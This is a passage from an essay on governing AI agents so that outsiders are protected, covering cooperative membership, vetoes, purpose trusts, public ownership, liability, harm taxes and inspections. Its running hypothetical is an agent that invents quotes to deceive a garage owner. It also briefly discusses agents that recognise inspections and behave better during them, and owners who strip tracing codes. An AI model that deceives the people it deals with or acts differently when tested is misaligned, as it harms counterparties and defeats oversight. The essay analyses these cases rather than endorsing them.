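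In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin argues that giving votes to people who lived near one another once made sense, because neighbours affected each other most often and most deeply. Now people regularly affect strangers far away. An AI agent can write to a garage abroad as easily as to one in the next street. Goodin also expects people who have votes to resist sharing them. If 60 couriers admitted 40 garage owners, each courier's share of the vote would fall from 1/60 to 1/100.

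For a widely used AI, "everyone who might be affected" could mean nearly everyone alive. Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, objects that with billions of participants, each person's contribution would be minuscule. Somebody would also have to decide who was affected, and somebody else would have to decide who made that decision. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* finds Goodin's reading the only coherent one, but concludes that under this reading the principle can no longer serve its original purpose of setting a group's boundaries.

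Gould would instead give outsiders a right to be heard when a decision could seriously affect their basic human rights. Worker-controlled firms would have this duty too, and could not meet it just by imagining what outsiders want. An abuse survivor would surely qualify if an AI could help a former partner find them. The garage owner would not qualify over $60, so the rule keeps the number of participants manageable by leaving out small harms, even when many people suffer them.

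*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) proposes weighting each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. If everyone voted selfishly and the weights matched the money at stake, a proposal would pass exactly when B was greater than H, which is also when a simple cost-benefit count would recommend it. But people would have reason to exaggerate their stakes, and a lie that moves $60 from a garage to a courier would produce a tie.

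### Wider membership

A cooperative can move towards the all-affected principle by admitting more of the people it affects. This is easy, but it helps only those who hear about the cooperative and have a reason to join. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on fisheries and irrigation systems to shared AI resources. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to let most people affected by the rules help change them. They also tend to have a clear boundary around the community, which inevitably leaves some people outside.

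Ostrom proposed organising larger systems in several levels. The couriers could run their own agent while a town-wide body of couriers, garages and customers set the rules for honest dealing. Some Italian community cooperatives instead serve non-members as well as members, as Bianchi describes in *With Members and For Members?*. This benefits non-members but does not by itself give them a say in the service.

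### Cooperatives with several kinds of member

*The Comparative Advantages of Single and Multi-Stakeholder Cooperatives* (Sacchetti and Birchall, 2018) explains that economists usually expect multi-stakeholder cooperatives to fail because their groups will disagree and governing them will cost too much. But leaving people out also has costs, which fall on the people left out. Suppose an AI service costs its members $35,000 a year to own and run, and does $20,000 of harm to outsiders. If giving outsiders votes raised the members' cost to $45,000 but cut the harm to $5,000, the total would fall from $55,000 to $50,000. The members would still be $10,000 worse off, so they might not agree.

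Italy has allowed social cooperatives, which provide care or employ disadvantaged people, to include several groups since 1991. Sacchetti and Birchall report how they divide power in practice:

| Who takes part | Share of social cooperatives |
|---|---|
| Several groups share control | 34% |
| Several groups are members, but only workers sit on the board | 29% |
| Workers and volunteers | 16% |
| Workers only | 21% |

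Service users are members in only about one in ten cooperatives. Sacchetti and Birchall suggest that workers look after users anyway, because the cooperative exists to help users and would lose its legitimacy if it didn't. If so, the cooperative's purpose protects users more than votes do.

Even equal representation may not give groups equal influence. At Eroski, the Spanish supermarket chain, customers and worker-owners each elect half of the board. Sacchetti and Birchall report that people who know the business think the workers' interests tend to dominate, because workers have much more at stake.

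In France, a type of cooperative called the SCIC must have as members its workers, the people who benefit from its services and at least one other group. Le Labo de l'ESS's *Les modèles socio-économiques des Scic* (2025) counts 1,417 SCICs. Of the 236 that answered a question about voting, 191 count votes by group. A flyer for housing cooperatives, *L'organisation cooperative* (2025), shows most groups with between 10% and 50% of the votes, however many members each has. Counting by group prevents a large group from outvoting a small one through numbers alone, but a group with 10% of the votes still has little say.

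Groupe Picri PAP Scic (2016), in *Les Scic, entreprises de demain*, studied a housing SCIC that serves very poor people, including some who had been living in squats. Its tenants and other beneficiaries had 10% of the votes and none of the ten board seats, while investors who backed its social aims had five. If each of the five voting groups voted as a bloc, this group's votes would change the result in only 3 of the 16 ways the others could vote. The researchers concluded from 41 interviews there and at a music SCIC that mixed membership is a legal safeguard but has little influence on how managers work. Only one of the 41 interviewees was a user, so the study provides little evidence of tenants' views.

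Mixed membership doesn't guarantee that anyone measures harm to non-members. Only 21% of the SCICs that answered Le Labo de l'ESS had undergone an environmental audit in the previous five years. There is no matching figure for ordinary companies, so SCICs may still be audited more often than average. Local authorities, which could speak for residents who aren't members, had invested in 100 of 236 SCICs.

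A courier cooperative could give local garages a class of votes. Decisions would take longer, and garages would have to find time to vote. In Abrardi and colleagues' model, including outsiders doesn't guarantee the best outcome. Garages in the next town would still have no vote.

### Board seats and vetoes

Outsiders could instead choose someone to represent them. Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, which Schneider co-wrote, proposes that AI companies set up councils of experts and members of the public, and that these councils might hold a board seat. Such a council must be independent to be useful. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports the criticism that when AI companies run public consultations, they choose the questions and need not follow the answers. A council with one board seat could at least put its own questions to the other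 directors, but they could outvote it.

A veto would give outsiders stronger protection. Suppose an action would earn members $90,000 and cost outsiders $60,000. Outsiders with a veto would block it unless the members paid them at least $60,000. Any payment between $60,000 and $90,000 would leave both sides better off, but they might never agree on the amount. Garage owners could also use a general veto to stop the agent from truthfully asking for a bulk discount, even though such a request isn't harm in the sense used here.

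The "golden share" that *Shared Code* describes is narrower. It lets an outside organisation stop a company only when the company breaks specific commitments, such as a ban on lying to suppliers. The French cooperative Commown (2025) gives each group of its members a similarly limited veto, since it can give up its cooperative status only if two-thirds of those voting in every group agree. No AI cooperative seems to have given outsiders a similar power over its agents. Outsiders could use such a power to stop a policy of lying, but not an unauthorised lie that nobody discovered.

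### Trusts with a fixed purpose

A perpetual purpose trust owns a company to serve a stated purpose rather than investors or members. If the couriers' trust had to make sure the agent dealt honestly with everyone it wrote to, including the garage owner, its trustees would have to forbid invented quotes even if all sixty couriers wanted the discount.

*Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes*, published in August 2026 by the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, proposes putting AI under such trusts. The trusts could pursue different public purposes, but all would put those purposes before profit. The article argues for this over a large government stake partly because the very rich have so much political power in the United States. But the variety of purposes is a risk for non-members, since a trust meant to raise couriers' incomes might allow the agent to lie.

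*Shared Code* cites the clothing company Patagonia, which moved to trust ownership to protect its environmental mission. It also warns that a trust-owned company usually needs positive cash flow before it can raise money, and most leading AI developers were still spending more than they earned. Founders also have to act before investors have enough power to resist. Weaker commitments can fail, as when investors pressured Etsy, an online marketplace, into giving up its plan to become a public benefit corporation. *Shared Code* calls Anthropic's trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, promising but unproven.

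A trust's purpose also needs someone to enforce it. OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity was too broad to settle most disputes, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI interpreted it. A trust would protect outsiders better if its terms named specific duties and gave an independent person the right to sue the trustees. Even then, those duties would not cover harms that the founders had not foreseen.

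### Ownership by the whole public

If a whole country owned an AI developer, most of the people it harmed at home would be among its owners. In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal (2024) considers several forms of public ownership, including public research laboratories, publicly provided models, investment funds that buy shares in AI companies, and outright nationalisation. He accepts that taxes might be enough to share AI's profits fairly, but thinks the case for public ownership is strongest if AI companies could become powerful enough to block the taxes and regulations that a democracy would otherwise adopt.

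RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stake. Data equity would go to people whose work trained a model, in proportion to their contribution. RadicalxChange wants an antitrust exemption that would let them bargain together, like the one American farmers have, and reports that the Trump administration now recommends something similar. Data equity would help writers whose work developers took without payment, but not a garage owner who had contributed no data. Contributors would also share in any profit from deceiving him.

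Public equity would belong to society as a whole. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would use a one-time tax, paid in shares, to transfer half the ownership of the largest American AI developers to a public fund. The fund would pay every American a dividend and, according to Jacobin, could also veto companies' decisions about AI.

Dividends could make the public less willing to use that veto. Suppose a harmful practice raises profits by $1 billion but costs a million people $2,000 each, for a net loss to society of $1 billion. The fund's half of the added profits would be worth about $1.47 to each of 340 million Americans. Nearly everyone would gain a little, so a selfish majority would let the practice continue. People at a RadicalxChange discussion similarly worried that a public paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies use it.

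RadicalxChange also describes a design that charges companies according to a model's value. Each developer would name a price for its model, pay a regular fee based on that price, and have to sell to any approved buyer who offered that amount. With a fee of 5%, a developer that valued its model at $10 billion would pay $500 million a year. Naming $4 billion instead would cut the fee to $200 million, but the developer might then have to sell the model for $4 billion. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer. The fee depends on what a model is worth, not on the harm it does. RadicalxChange concedes that the highest bidder may be whoever can extract the most money from the model, which could be what the public wants to prevent.

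National ownership also excludes foreigners. Americans are about one in 24 of the world's people, so a selfish American public would pay to prevent a worldwide harm only if the benefit to the world was more than 24 times the cost. National ownership would still protect non-members far better than a cooperative of 50 members could, but Dahl's friend in Latin America would have no vote. No country has yet owned a leading AI developer in this way, so the arguments for and against it are mostly theoretical.

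### Making the owner pay damages

Liability law makes cooperatives, companies and governments alike pay for the harms they cause. The expected cost of causing a harm is q × D, where q is the probability that victims discover it and win in court, and D is the damages they are then awarded. Selfish couriers would stop the lies only if this cost exceeded the $60 they gained. If one garage in 100 discovered the lie and won, damages would have to exceed $6,000. The triple damages of American antitrust law would be enough only if at least a third of victims won. Higher awards can make up for rare detection, but they also encourage weak claims and may make honest businesses too cautious.

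Some victims of AI agents also have trouble finding out whose agent harmed them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to an account. An authorised body, such as the police, puts an unusual reference code into a message that the agent will read. The agent passes the message to its model, and the company hosting the model searches its records from those few minutes for the code. The matching record identifies the account. If the agent's owner rewrites incoming messages to remove such codes, investigators can instead use a rare combination of topic and tone that the agent needs to do its task.

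Chocron and colleagues found that the codes worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. But the method requires a host that keeps records and cooperates, and it does not cover people who run a model on their own machines. The Inference Cooperative's encrypted enclaves, which protect members' privacy, could also defeat the method and make it harder for outsiders to get compensation.

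Tracing would not help the garage owner much, because he already knows whose van he repaired. He would struggle to discover that the quote was invented. Liability is more useful for large and visible harms, such as a break-in at another company, if the agent's owner can pay. The Inference Cooperative's monthly dues would cover very little damage. The law could require agents' owners to carry insurance, but this would raise the cost of starting a cooperative.

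### Taxing the harm

A tax suits harms that a government can measure but that are too widespread for individual lawsuits, such as pollution from data centres. The earlier illustration, in which each unit of an AI service cost $20 to supply and did $30 of harm to outsiders, shows the effect of a tax equal to the harm, or $30 per unit. The totals include the tax revenue because the public can spend it.

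| Owner | Units without tax | Total benefit without tax | Units with $30 tax | Total benefit with $30 tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 80 | $800 | 50 | $1,250 |
| Investor-owned monopoly | 40 | $1,200 | 25 | $938 |

With the tax, the cooperative supplies the best amount, while the monopoly, which was already supplying too little, supplies even less. A tax on harm therefore removes the monopoly's main advantage for outsiders and makes member ownership the better choice in this example.

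The government would not need to measure the harm exactly. If it underestimated the harm by half and set the tax at $15, the cooperative would supply 65 units and the total would be about $1,138, achieving three-quarters of the possible improvement. But outsiders would be compensated only if the government chose to give them the money, and people downwind in another country probably wouldn't get any. A tax on each request would also not discourage lying, because it would be the same for honest and dishonest messages.

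### Rules for every owner

Regulation can forbid invented quotes by every group, which a vote by the couriers can't do. The Basque survey of eco-innovation gives some evidence that regulation changes behaviour where ownership does not.

Inspectors could pose as garages and then require the cooperative to show the quote behind each of its agent's claims, so a regulator wouldn't have to wait for a garage owner to notice that the agent had cheated him. If the agent lied in 8 of every 100 negotiations, 50 independent tests would have about a 98% chance of catching at least one lie. The tests would be less reliable if the agent could recognise them and behave better than usual.

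Inspections are also harder for small organisations to afford. A $20,000 yearly inspection would cost each member of a 50-person cooperative $400, more than two years' dues at $15 a month, but a company with a million customers would pay only two cents per customer. To keep small cooperatives in business, a government could pay for the inspections or test the commonly used models once for everybody.

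How well rules protect non-members also depends on who writes them. Regulators can side with the industry they oversee, as they may have done with the dairy farmers, and Furendal's worry about powerful AI companies applies to regulators too. Gould would give outsiders much of their say in public bodies that supervise many firms, because no single firm can hear from everyone it affects. Those bodies would still have trouble enforcing rules against an agent that wrote to local garages from a private computer abroad.
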